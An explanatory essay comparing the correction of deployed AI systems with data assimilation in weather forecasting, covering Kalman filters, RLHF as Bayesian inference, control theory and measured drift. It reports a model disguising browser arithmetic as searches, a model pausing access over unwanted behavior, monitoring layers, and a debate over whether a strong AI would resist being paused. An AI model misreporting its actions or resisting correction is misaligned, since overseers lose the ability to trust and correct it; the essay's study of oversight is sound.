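# What AI oversight can learn from data assimilation about correcting drifting behavior

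## How weather forecasts and deployed AI systems are corrected

Data assimilation is a set of methods for keeping a running forecast model close to reality by correcting it with incomplete, noisy measurements. Most of these methods originated in weather forecasting, and people now also use them for oceans, air quality, oil reservoirs and highway traffic. Companies that run AI systems do something that looks similar. After release, they monitor a model's behavior, compare it with what they intended, and patch or retrain the system when the two differ. The people and tools that judge an AI system's behavior and decide on corrections are its overseer. An overseer tries to catch drift, which is a change over time in a deployed AI system's behavior, away from what its developers intended.

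### Why a forecast needs correcting

A weather model is a program that starts from the state of the atmosphere and steps the equations of moving air and heat forward in time. A system's state is the full set of quantities that determine what it does next. In a weather model, these are the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at each point of a grid around the globe. Even a very good model, left to run on its own, ends up describing weather that is not happening. Its starting state contains errors, its equations simplify things like clouds smaller than the grid spacing, and the atmosphere is chaotic, so small early errors grow large. Edward Lorenz found this error growth in 1963 in a toy model of the atmosphere. Fearnhead and Künsch (2017), in *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation*, give it as the reason forecasters have to take in new observations often.

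Mapping the observations without a model would not work either. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces global forecasts for its member states. According to its *Fact sheet* on data assimilation, observations are unevenly spread and contain errors, while a short forecast from the previous estimate already contains much of the information from earlier observations. There are also far fewer observations than variables to correct. According to Isaksen's (2013) course slides for users of ECMWF forecasts, the centre used 11 to 13 million observations twice a day to correct 80 million model variables, which is six or seven variables per observation.

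### The assimilation cycle

Weather forecasters correct drift by repeating a short loop. They run the model forward from their last best estimate of the state, typically six hours at a time for large-scale weather, to produce the background, a forecast that doesn't yet use the new measurements. Many of those measurements are of things the model does not contain. For instance, a satellite instrument records radiation, while the model holds temperature and humidity. Forecasters therefore need an observation operator, a rule for calculating what an instrument would read in any given state. They apply it to the background and subtract the predicted reading from the real one. The difference is called the innovation. A weight called the gain turns the innovation into a correction, which forecasters add to the background to get the analysis, the corrected estimate of the state. The next forecast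 starts from the analysis.

Engineers who track aircraft or steer robots use the same loop and call it filtering. Its standard form is the Kalman filter. Rudolf Kálmán invented it in 1960, and its first use was on the Apollo flights to the Moon.

One variable is enough to see how the gain works. Say the background temperature at some town is 10 degrees, with an error variance of 4 (variance is the average squared error, so the forecast is typically off by about 2 degrees). A thermometer there reads 13, with an error variance of 1. The innovation is 3. The lecture slides *Statistical Data Assimilation* (2026) contain the derivation of the best gain, which comes out as the background variance divided by the sum of the two variances:

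- gain = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8
- analysis = 10 + 0.8 × (13 − 10) = 12.4
- analysis variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

The formula gives the weight that minimizes the variance of the analysis error. For any weight w, that error is w times the thermometer's error plus (1 − w) times the background's error. If the two errors are unrelated and average out to zero, the variance is w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 4. This is smallest at w = 0.8, where it equals 0.8, lower than the variance of either the thermometer (1) or the background (4). A plain average, with w = 0.5, would have a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the thermometer alone.

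The formula for the variance does not include the thermometer reading. If the thermometer had shown 30 degrees, the computed variance would still be 0.8, so a forecaster who put in the wrong error sizes could not tell from the variance. According to ECMWF's *Assimilation methods*, the centre's forecasts are based on the same kind of weighted average, so working out the errors is an essential part of the research.

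Now let the model run on. Suppose its dynamics double any error by the time of the next measurement. Variance grows with the square of the error, so 0.8 becomes 3.2, and the next thermometer reading gets a gain of 3.2 / 4.2, or about 0.76. If the readings stopped, the variance would go from 3.2 to 12.8 to 51.2. (The full filter also adds a term at each step for faults in the model itself.)

### Correcting what nobody measured

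With many variables, the gain becomes a table of weights, one for each pairing of a variable with a measurement. This lets forecasters correct their estimates for places where they have no instruments. To do this, they need the covariance of the background errors, which measures how much the errors in two variables tend to vary together.

A second town in the example has no thermometer. Its background is 8 degrees with variance 4, and its errors have a covariance of 3 with those of the first town, so when the model is too cold in one town it is usually too cold in the other. The gain for the second town is this covariance divided by the variance of the innovation, 3 / (4 + 1) = 0.6. The innovation of 3 degrees in the first town therefore raises the second town's estimate by 1.8, to 9.8, and the variance there falls from 4 to 2.2. If the covariance were zero, the gain would also be zero, and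 the second town's estimate would stay at 8 however wrong that was.

The general formula has the same form, K = P Hᵀ (H P Hᵀ + R)⁻¹, where K is the gain, H is the observation operator, P holds the variances and covariances of the background errors, and R holds those of the measurement errors. For 80 million variables, P would have 6.4 million billion entries, far too many to propagate through a forecast.

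The ensemble Kalman filter, which Geir Evensen proposed in 1994, avoids this problem by using a set of parallel forecasts, called an ensemble, whose spread represents the uncertainty of the estimate. The forecaster starts each forecast, or member, from a slightly different state and runs it through the full model. If the members that are warm in the first town are mostly warm in the second, that pattern is the covariance, and the forecaster can compute a gain from it without writing out P. Each member then receives its own correction. The members are independent except in the gain calculation, so the work is easy to divide among many processors.

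Variational methods correct the model's state by searching for the best fit to both the previous forecast and the observations. ECMWF's version, 4D-Var, has been in operation since 1997 and now uses a 12-hour window of observations. The program adjusts the state at the start of the window, runs the model through it, and calculates a penalty that grows as the adjusted state departs from the previous forecast and as the run departs from the observations. It repeats these steps until it finds a good compromise between the two. Because the model's physics links the state at each hour to the next, an observation late in the window can correct the state at the start.

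The penalty still depends on an estimate of the background errors. ECMWF's anniversary history, *Fifty years of data assimilation at ECMWF*, reports that the centre originally took its estimates from climate statistics and held them fixed, and that they were often wrong in fast-changing weather such as a developing tropical cyclone. Since 2010 the centre has run several 4D-Var assimilations side by side with slightly perturbed inputs, partly to estimate from their spread how uncertain the background is each day.

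### How developers correct an AI system

A language model, such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, produces text from its input using billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. An AI system's behavior also depends on its context (the conversation so far, the developer's standing instructions, and any results from its tools) and on any memory it keeps between sessions. The system's state consists of its weights, context and memory, along with the dispositions they produce.

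Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to fit a model's weights to human wishes. It trains the model toward outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. It usually starts with a model that can already answer questions. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and raters mark the one they prefer. Comparing two answers consistently is easier than scoring each out of ten.

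People cannot read enough answers to guide a whole training run, so the developers train a second network, the reward model, on the raters' choices to score each answer. They usually calculate the probability that a rater would prefer the first of two answers as 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. A difference of zero gives a probability of 50 percent, and a difference of one gives about 73 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

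The next step is to update the policy, the technical term for the model that is learning to act. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving far from the starting model, because the reward model has learned only from answers like those the raters saw and its scores become unreliable for very different text.

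Developers test a candidate model before releasing it. The methods in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) include fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and internal use, adversarial auditing, and simulated deployment. Simulated deployment most resembles a weather forecast because it produces a number that can later be checked against what happened. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had held with an earlier OpenAI model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders counted 20 kinds of misbehavior in the replies, and the researchers used the counts to predict how often each kind would occur after release. Once the model was released, they ran the same graders on real traffic.

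Over three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Where a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation predicted the right direction 84 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model was about as accurate overall, largely because many of the rates hardly changed. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

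Measurement continues after release. A monitor is a program, often an AI model, that reads a deployed system's actions or reasoning and flags problems. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring for the AI agents that OpenAI's own staff use. The first layer consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal signals. These are followed by an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response.

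In ordinary chats, users' reactions can also reveal faults. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used AI judges to search past conversations for places where the user's mood worsened and assess whether the assistant had caused it. Those conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's written rules for model behavior. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, but the assistant's code deleted entire rows. The user discovered the fault by running the code and came back to complain.

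The response to a flag depends on how deep the problem goes. Developers can patch a system without changing its weights by rewriting the standing instructions, blocking an action, removing a tool or suspending access. Retraining changes the weights and takes longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one full correction cycle. The company had given some of its staff monitored access to a model for long autonomous tasks, saw unwanted behavior that its tests had not covered, and paused access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can halt it. When it replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

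### Where changed behavior comes from

A deployed system can begin to behave differently because it has new weights, its context or memory has grown, or the world has changed around it. New weights are the easiest cause to spot because they arrive on a known date. For example, calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1. New weights also bring changes that developers want. Sheahan's judges found fewer untrue statements from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, but they also found a less colloquial tone, which matched complaints about GPT-5's lack of warmth.

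Context can change a model's behavior while its weights stay the same. An agent that has been working for days has a long record of its own earlier steps in its context, and everything in that record affects its next step. Two copies with identical weights can therefore come to behave differently, and the change may vanish when a new session starts without the old context. OpenAI found that its models were worse at retaining instructions over long runs, and that training them specifically for this kept them aligned for longer.

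The model and its instructions can also stay the same while the circumstances around them change. Users bring new kinds of tasks, someone connects a new tool, or something happens in the news. One user in Sheahan's collection had just felt a strong earthquake and asked where the epicenter was. The assistant, relying on outdated sources, named a different earthquake and stuck to its answer when the user questioned it.

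Williams and colleagues have some evidence on the size of such shifts. They compared how much each rate of misbehavior varied within a single model's deployment with how much it changed from one model to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between models, although the biggest changes came with new models. OpenAI was also updating its standing instructions and making other adjustments during those deployments, so the variation cannot be attributed entirely to changes in the world.

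A forecaster corrects an estimate of the atmosphere, while an AI developer changes the system itself, so it is unclear how closely the continual correction of AI resembles data assimilation. A forecaster's estimate can also drift away from the atmosphere's true state even as new measurements arrive. What do those failures imply about misaligned behavior that feedback never reaches?

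## Is continual correction of an AI a form of data assimilation?

Comparing AI oversight with weather forecasting requires deciding which part of oversight corresponds to the atmosphere. The AI could be the forecast that people correct or the weather they are trying to understand. Each choice explains different things about how developers correct AI systems, and each is inaccurate in different ways.

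### Two ways to match the parts

Suppose the AI is the forecast, and what people intend it to do is the truth it should follow. Feedback, such as a rater's choice between two answers, is then a noisy measurement of that intent, and the retrained model is the analysis.

If the AI is compared to the weather, its dispositions are the hidden state, the overseer's beliefs about them are the estimate, and tests and monitors supply the measurements. Retraining is then a separate act of control. Ordinary forecasting has no equivalent because forecasters don't change the atmosphere.

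| In data assimilation | AI as forecast | AI as weather |
|---|---|---|
| True state | What people want | The AI's dispositions |
| Background | The AI before retraining | What the overseer expects of the AI |
| Measurement | Ratings and complaints | Test results and monitor flags |
| Analysis | The AI after retraining | The overseer's revised beliefs |
| Control | None | Retraining, patching, suspending access |

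Treating the AI as the forecast explains why developers move a model only part of the way toward what raters prefer. Ratings are noisy, and a model that followed every rating in full would learn the noise along with the preferences. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two early RLHF projects in which raters agreed with each other 68 and 72 percent of the time. The analogy also gives a way to think about how feedback on some prompts changes answers to others, much as a thermometer reading in one town corrects the estimate for the next town.

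Rater disagreement is also where the match starts to fail. Two thermometers that disagree about one temperature can't both be right, but two raters who disagree may simply want different things. Korbak and colleagues doubt that a reward model has any single truth to fit. Another problem is that an AI acts. A forecast only has to describe the atmosphere correctly, but an AI could have an accurate picture of what people want and still do something else.

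Treating the AI as the weather avoids that problem, because the question becomes what the system is disposed to do. This approach also fits the simulated deployments that Williams and colleagues ran at OpenAI. The rate of calculator hacking they predicted was the background, and the gap between that prediction and the much higher rate after release was the innovation.

This match is incomplete because overseers have no equations for how a model's dispositions change, as forecasters do for how air moves. They also lack error variances, so they can't calculate a gain and must judge for themselves how far to revise their beliefs after a bad test result. Still, this match seems to describe oversight after release better than the forecast match does, while the forecast match better describes a single round of training.

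### RLHF as a Bayesian update

For a round of RLHF, the match with assimilation is more than a loose analogy. The penalty that developers usually apply for moving far from the starting model, or reference policy, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π(x) for the probability that the new model gives to a response x, and π₀(x) for its probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the responses that the new model writes, and it is zero when the two models agree. Training then looks for the policy with the highest value of

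- average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where the number β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible policy is

- π\*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward for response x, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

The proof starts by rewriting the objective as β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*). The first term is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof of the same result for whole runs of an AI agent.

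The formula has the form of Bayes' theorem, which revises the old probability of each possibility by multiplying it by a factor for how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescaling the results. Here the reference policy supplies the old probabilities and the reward supplies the evidence.

Variational assimilation uses the same rule. For one variable measured directly, its cost is

- J(x) = (x − x_b)² / 2P + (y − x)² / 2R

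where x_b is the background, y is the measurement, and P and R are their error variances. For the town with the thermometer in the earlier example, the cost is lowest at 12.4 degrees, the same analysis that the gain produced. The 4D-Var formula in *Using Diffusion Models to do Data Assimilation* (2025) has the same two terms, with many variables in place of one:

- J(x) = ½ (x − x_b)ᵀ P⁻¹ (x − x_b) + ½ (y − H(M(x)))ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − H(M(x)))

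In this version x is the state at the start of the window, M runs the forecast model forward to the time of the measurement, and H is the observation operator. *VAE-Var* (2024) explains that this kind of cost function comes from Bayes' theorem, and that the state that minimizes it is the most probable one.

The two formulas can be compared term by term if we flip the sign of the RLHF objective and divide it by β. Training then minimizes KL(π, π₀) − (average reward)/β. The KL penalty corresponds to the background term, since it grows as the model departs from where it started. The reward corresponds to the observation term, and β to the measurement error variance R. A smaller β gives the reward more weight.

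Suppose a model has two possible responses to a prompt, A and B, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 under the reference policy. The reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. With β = 0.5, the factor exp(reward/β) is 1 for A and about 7.39 for B. Multiplying the probabilities by these factors gives 0.9 and 0.739, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.55 and 0.45. The model now writes B almost half the time, but A is still more likely despite its lower score. With β = 0.1, the factor for B is about 22,000, and the probabilities become 0.0004 and 0.9996. With β = 5, B only rises from 0.10 to 0.12.

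Without any penalty, the best policy would produce only the response with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Probabilities also mean different things in the two fields. A forecaster's probabilities express uncertainty about one real atmosphere, so a narrower distribution is better, provided it is right. A language model's probabilities also produce the variety in its answers, which developers usually want to keep.

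A reward also differs from a thermometer reading because it only ranks responses and gives the model no value to match. When a thermometer reading equals the background's prediction, the innovation is zero and the forecaster changes nothing. But if the developer in the example repeats the training at β = 0.5, each time using the latest model as the new reference, the probability of B goes from 0.45 to 0.86 to 0.98, even though the reward model contains no new information about what people want. A fixed reference policy prevents this, but then the background doesn't get the regular updates it gets in weather forecasting.

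The formula also describes an ideal end point that a real training run only approximates. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers little help in choosing settings such as β, whereas forecasters try to estimate R from their instruments' errors. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often changed little compared with stopping training early. In one experiment it cites, the penalty increased the reward from the reward model at the same KL distance, but not the true reward. The penalty is nevertheless still in use, and papers from 2026 include it in their standard formula for RLHF.

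Other parts of AI also fit this mathematics. *Filtering Beats Fine-Tuning* (Kiruluta, 2026) models how a language model adapts to its prompt as a Kalman filter. The hidden state is a small set of numbers describing the task, each token (a word or piece of a word) is a measurement, and the weights stay frozen. The derivation treats the model as roughly linear and the noise as Gaussian (bell-shaped). Here the AI does the assimilating, without an overseer. Bayes' theorem covers almost any revision of probabilities by evidence, so a formal match is a weak reason to expect the practical lessons of forecasting to carry over.

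### Estimating a system and changing it

A bad analysis doesn't change the atmosphere, so forecasters can correct it six hours later with new observations of the same atmosphere. But when an overseer retrains a model based on a mistaken belief, the retraining changes the model, so the next round of tests measures a different system.

Some weather researchers study estimation and control together. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) describes the control simulation experiment that Miyoshi and Sun proposed in 2022. A computer simulation stands in for the real atmosphere, and an assimilation system estimates its state from synthetic observations. A separate controller, which has no direct access to the simulated atmosphere, uses the estimate to choose small interventions and applies them to the simulation. Ensemble forecasts help it find interventions that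 the chaotic dynamics will amplify. The calculations for estimation and control can be very similar. In 2024 Sawada used an ensemble Kalman filter to choose the interventions, having noticed that the filter minimizes nearly the same kind of objective function as a common control method. Control still differs from estimation because it moves the world itself toward a target instead of updating an estimate to match the world.

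In one important case, engineers can design the estimator and the controller separately. *Revisiting the separation principle in stochastic control*, by Georgiou and Lindquist, defines the separation principle as the statement that, under suitable conditions, designing a controller splits into a filtering problem and a problem of control with the state known. The classic conditions are linear dynamics, linear measurements, Gaussian noise, and a penalty that grows with the square of the deviation and of the control effort. Under these conditions, engineers can achieve the best possible performance by building the best Kalman filter and the best controller for a fully known state, then giving the controller the filter's estimate in place of the true state.

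This works because control can't affect the estimation error in a linear system. If a room is at 15 degrees and the estimate is 14, a heater that adds 5 degrees takes the room to 20 and the estimate to 19. The error is still 1 degree, and it would be the same however much heat the heater added. But if the heater adds 5 degrees only when the room is below 15, the real room stays at 15 while the estimate rises to 19. The estimate is now 4 degrees too high instead of 1 degree too low. This heater is nonlinear, and with it the choice of control changes how accurately the engineer knows the temperature.

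*Dual control of stochastic nonlinear systems* (Tse, Meier and Bar-Shalom, 1971) develops a method for this situation that chooses each action partly for its effect on later estimates. Even a small departure from the linear case can make the separation principle fail. *On Separation Principle for Linear Quadratic Control with Input Saturation* (Fu, 2004) shows that a limit on the strength of the control is enough, even if the system is otherwise linear.

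Control can also spoil the measurements. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, study systems where the sensor reading is (C₀ + C₁u) × x plus noise, with x the state and u the control. If C₀ is 1 and C₁ is −0.5, a control of u = 2 makes the bracket zero, and the sensor records only noise. The standard controller ignores this effect and can choose that value. Sattar and colleagues prove that when it does, in a simple two-step case with a sufficiently accurate sensor, its choice is a local maximum of the cost function it should minimize. The best controller chooses a higher or lower value so that the reading still contains information about the state.

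Retraining a language model is far from linear, and it can alter what the overseer's tests detect. For example, if developers train a model on the same tests they use to judge it, good results are no longer much evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Sattar and colleagues also prove that the estimation error stays bounded under any control if control can't affect some part of the measurement and that part is enough to work out the state. By analogy, a sensible precaution for AI would be to keep some tests out of training altogether, but the theorem doesn't cover neural networks, so it doesn't guarantee that this would work.

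Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, writes the AI-as-weather match as a small set of equations. The model's weights w change through training updates u and random noise ξ, and an overseer sees one safety score y, which also contains noise v:

- wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − uₜ + ξₜ
- yₜ = cᵀwₜ + vₜ

A Kalman filter estimates the weights from the scores, and a controller chooses the next update from that estimate. Perrier uses the separation principle to show that this combination is optimal. The result is correct for the toy model, but it depends on the linear equations. Having only a single score is also a serious limitation, because without updates and noise the weights in this model don't change, so every score measures the same combination of them, cᵀw. Treating the weights as the hidden quantity is a little odd, since developers can read the weights but don't know how a system with those weights will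 behave.

### Alignment as a feedback control problem

In *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that developers could keep correcting an AI's values during recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a system repeatedly improves itself or builds its successor. Some theorists fear that any small error in the first system's values would grow, so developers would have to get those values exactly right at the start. Millidge compares this to reaching Mars by launching a rocket at the perfect angle and never touching the controls again. Real spacecraft measure and correct their course, so the launch only has to leave errors small enough to correct. Millidge thinks some current models, such as Anthropic's Claude, may already be good enough as a starting point.

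Readers commenting on the post objected that engineers know the physics of spaceflight, while nobody knows the equivalent for self-improvement. Millidge's argument already contains a partial answer, since controllers can work with crude models. A thermostat regulates a house without simulating its air currents. But crude models work only while the system stays near its target, where it responds roughly linearly. Another reader doubted that AI would respond this way, because self-improvement proceeds in finite steps and a small change can greatly alter the results. Perrier points to hybrid control theory, which covers systems that mix gradual change with sudden jumps, though an engineer still has to know enough about the jumps to model them.

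The argument then needs four things to be true. The first is that developers have good sensors, meaning tests that are quick enough to run regularly and cover most of the ways a model could become misaligned. Millidge considers an AI almost fully observable in theory, since its developers have its weights and internal signals, but accepts that using this access would probably take major advances in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. A commenter replied that developers currently have no reliable way to tell how close a model is to its target, and that controllers are only as good as the feedback they get. With a good measure, the commenter added, developers could just adjust the weights until the measure was right, and wouldn't need control theory. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because repeatedly adjusting weights in response to a measure is feedback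 control, and a system that keeps changing would keep needing it. But the commenter is still right that developers need a way to measure misalignment before they can use control theory to correct it.

Developers also need actuators, which are ways to change the model. Millidge lists retraining, editing what a model has learned, and steering vectors, which shift the model's internal signals as it runs. Together, these must cover every direction in which the model could drift, and each must move the model in the direction its operator expects, even if nobody knows exactly how far.

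It is not safe to assume such coverage. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a test of one weak actuator, the corrections a user gives during a conversation. The aim was to control the formality of text written by Gemma3-4B, a small language model. After five turns, the formality levels reachable from at least 90 percent of starting prompts covered barely half the range. Retraining is more powerful than conversation, but the test shows why coverage has to be checked.

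The next requirement is a set-point, the target from which the controller measures deviations. A thermostat's set-point is a temperature, but an AI's would have to be a usable definition of good behavior, which one commenter called very vague at present. Perrier considers a related objection, Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Perrier replies that every method based on optimization has this problem, and that control theory at least has tools for designing against the worst case. This is a reasonable defense of control theory against rival methods, but it does not settle what the target should be.

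Finally, deviations have to be corrected quickly, because long delays can make a controllable system uncontrollable. If a deviation doubles every week and takes three weeks to find and fix, it will be eight times its original size by then. Millidge argues that AI has an advantage over most physical systems here, because developers could pause it after each round of self-improvement to test and correct it before continuing.

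Pausing only works if the AI doesn't resist, and whether it would resist may be the most important disagreement. Millidge expects a mostly aligned system to accept a pause, or at least not to work hard against it. One commenter thought that this misreads the pessimists. In the commenter's account, they argue that the first system will already have the wrong goals, not that small errors will grow, and that it will accept correction only because it is too weak to gain anything by resisting. If so, the feedback loop would appear to work through all the early rounds and fail once the system became strong enough, so smooth early rounds would be poor evidence for either view.

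### Fast and slow corrections

Millidge's loop corrects a model between rounds of training, but an AI agent can also go wrong in the middle of a task. Perrier proposes an Alignment Control Stack of ten layers at which people can measure and control an AI system, from physical hardware up to society as a whole. Training is layer 5, the model's outputs are layer 6, and preferences and rewards are layer 8. A fault found in a high layer often needs a fix in a lower one, as when harm to the public leads a developer to change the training data. The stack sorts controls by where they act, which helps people see how two safeguards might interfere with each other, but not which ones act soon enough.

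Amo Alonso and Pavone sort corrections to a model by speed. They describe a running model as a set of nested loops. Each exchange with a user or a tool requires the model to generate a whole reply, each token of the reply requires a full pass through the network's layers, and each layer mixes information from all the tokens so far. Weight updates are slower than all of these. They regard both weight updates and corrections during use as feedback, acting on different states at different speeds. They argue for corrections during use on the grounds that no training run can anticipate every user, task and setting.

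In one of their examples, the controller acts inside the network's layers. Researchers fit a linear sensor that reads a feature, such as negative sentiment, from the network's internal signals, and choose an allowed range for it. If the top of the range is 0.6 and the reading is 0.9, the controller makes the smallest change to the signals that lowers the reading by 0.3. If the reading is already in range, the controller does nothing. On Llama-3-8B, an open language model, this reduced negativity while the text stayed as natural as before. The calculation resembles a Kalman correction, since it multiplies a difference by a weight, but it changes the running system rather than an estimate of it.

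The outermost loop, where the model interacts with users and tools, is harder to control. An overseer there can add instructions and observe the model's actions, but can't observe or set everything outside the model that affects what happens next. Amo Alonso and Pavone think control at this level should be a last line of defense, because the inner loops have already finished by the time it acts. Retraining, a slower correction, can fail when the reward no longer reflects what people want. A KL penalty limits how far retraining moves the model's answers from the reference policy's, but it can't repair the reward.

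OpenAI combined fast and slow corrections when it retrained its long-running model and added a monitor that could halt a run. Researchers have mostly not explored how to design such combinations. Amo Alonso and Pavone write that researchers have so far built and tested controllers for one loop at a time, and that a correction in a slow loop changes the conditions for every faster loop. For instance, retraining a model could change its internal signals enough that a sensor built before the retraining no longer measures them correctly. Engineers have methods for coordinating fast and slow controllers in factories and aircraft, but nobody has yet applied them to the full set of loops in a generative model.

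## When small deviations grow and when they die out

How soon an overseer has to correct a deviation depends on whether it would grow or shrink without correction, and how fast. In weather models, some deviations shrink on their own while others double every few days, and researchers have calculated these rates. AI researchers have measured drift in several settings, but they know much less about whether a small deviation makes a larger one more likely.

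### Unstable, neutral and stable directions

Suppose a forecaster runs the same model twice from starting states that differ very slightly. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the long-run average rate at which the difference grows or shrinks:

- difference after time t ≈ starting difference × e^(λt)

If λ is positive, the difference doubles every 0.693/λ units of time (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). This formula applies only while the difference is small. The difference stops growing once it is as large as the ordinary variation in the weather.

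Carrassi, Trevisan and colleagues (2008), in *Controlling instabilities along a 3DVar analysis cycle*, used a simplified model of the mid-latitude atmosphere in which the fastest-growing errors double every 2.2 days, so their growth rate λ is about 0.315 per day. An error of 0.1 degrees becomes 0.2 degrees after 2.2 days and 3.2 degrees after 11 days. Halving the starting error delays reaching 3.2 degrees by only 2.2 days, but frequent correction helps much more. They assimilated observations every 12 hours. Such an error grows by about 17 percent in that time, so removing 15 percent of it at each analysis would be enough to keep it from growing.

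A system has as many exponents as it has state variables. Each exponent belongs to a direction, which is a combination of variables that change together. Errors grow along unstable directions, where the exponent is positive, and die out along stable ones, where it is negative. If errors along a stable direction halve every day, an error of 0.1 degrees falls below 0.001 degrees in a week.

Errors along a neutral direction, where the exponent is zero, neither grow nor shrink on average. *Data assimilation for chaotic dynamics* (Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues, 2020) explains that a system evolving continuously under fixed laws generally has at least one neutral direction, which points along the system's path. For example, a forecast that is correct except for running ten minutes late will, on average, stay about ten minutes late.

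### Why most directions are stable

The sum of all the exponents gives the rate at which a small cloud of starting states changes in volume. In a dissipative system, such as a fluid with friction, the sum is negative and the cloud shrinks. In Lorenz's three-variable toy model of the atmosphere, with one common choice of settings, errors double about 2.2 times per unit of model time along one direction, stay the same along another, and halve about 32 times along the third. The cloud therefore becomes long and thin as it loses almost all its volume.

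A system whose exponents have a negative sum can still have many unstable directions, because one very stable direction could outweigh them. In the atmosphere, though, friction and mixing damp most patterns of error, and relatively few draw energy from the large-scale flow faster than they lose it. The simplified atmospheric model has 14,784 variables but only 24 positive exponents. According to *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017), errors in such systems often stay within a small unstable and neutral part of the state space, which is one reason forecasters can manage with far fewer observations than variables.

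Nobody has a comparable count for an AI system, and it isn't obvious that these systems have anything like friction. The closest equivalents are probably the things that pull behavior back toward a fixed reference, such as the KL penalty during training or the developer's standing instructions during use.

### Does generated text amplify small differences?

A language model adds each token it writes to its own input, so an early difference can affect everything that follows. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) reviews about 200 papers on such dynamics and reports that nobody has measured the Lyapunov exponent of ordinary text generation. One difficulty is that tokens are discrete. A tiny change in the model's internal signals has no effect on the text until it changes which token the model chooses, and then the effect is suddenly large.

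*Chaos in reason* (2026) reports that when models write out their reasoning, pairs of nearly identical runs typically stay close for a while, then jump apart when they select different tokens. These jumps suggest strong sensitivity to small changes, but they also prevent a reliable estimate of an overall exponent. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) removes the jumps by studying an artificial version of generation that feeds back a blend of the possible next tokens, and this version can have a positive exponent. The blend is most sensitive when the model divides its probability among several tokens with very different internal representations, because a small change in the scores then moves the blend a long way.

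Some deviations make themselves more likely to continue. When GPT-2, a language model from 2019, starts repeating a phrase, each repetition makes the next more probable. In three such loops, Farid measured how far the repeated token's score was ahead of the highest-scoring alternative. The lead grew at first and then leveled off.

None of this shows whether small deviations from intended behavior grow, because two runs can use different words from the second sentence onward and both do what the user asked. To study drift, researchers have to measure behavior against some standard.

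### Drift within a conversation

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, questioned the common view that a model strays further from its instructions the longer a conversation lasts. At each turn they compared the tested model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, which had the original goal and the full conversation and served as the reference policy. They call the KL divergence between the two D, and describe its course with a recurrence:

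- Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g is a systematic bias, caused for instance by imperfect memory, η is bounded random noise, and δ is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder of the goal. If g becomes negative when D is large, D can settle at a steady level. For example, if g(D) = 2 − 0.25D, the steady level without corrections is 8, where g is zero. A correction of 0.5 at every turn lowers it to 6.

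In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in a formal academic tone, within a word limit, while the user asked for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. The conversations lasted eight turns, with reminders at turns 3 and 6. The other task used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations about shopping and flights. The tested models played the customers and had to remember the customers' goals. The models were Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion weights, and Qwen 2, with 7 billion.

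Each model's divergence fluctuated around its own level and didn't keep rising. On τ-bench, reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12 percent. With the reminders, an AI judge also scored alignment higher, for example 3.4 out of five instead of 2.7 for the larger Llama.

Dongre and colleagues also tested for a restoring force by fitting a straight line, change in D = a + bD, where D is the divergence at the current turn. A negative b means high values tend to be followed by falls. For the larger Llama on the rewriting task, b was −1.05, which makes the next value about 15.5 − 0.05D, so the next turn's divergence barely depended on the current one. Unrelated random numbers would also give a slope near −1, so the negative slope is evidence against steady accumulation but only weak evidence that anything pulls the model back.

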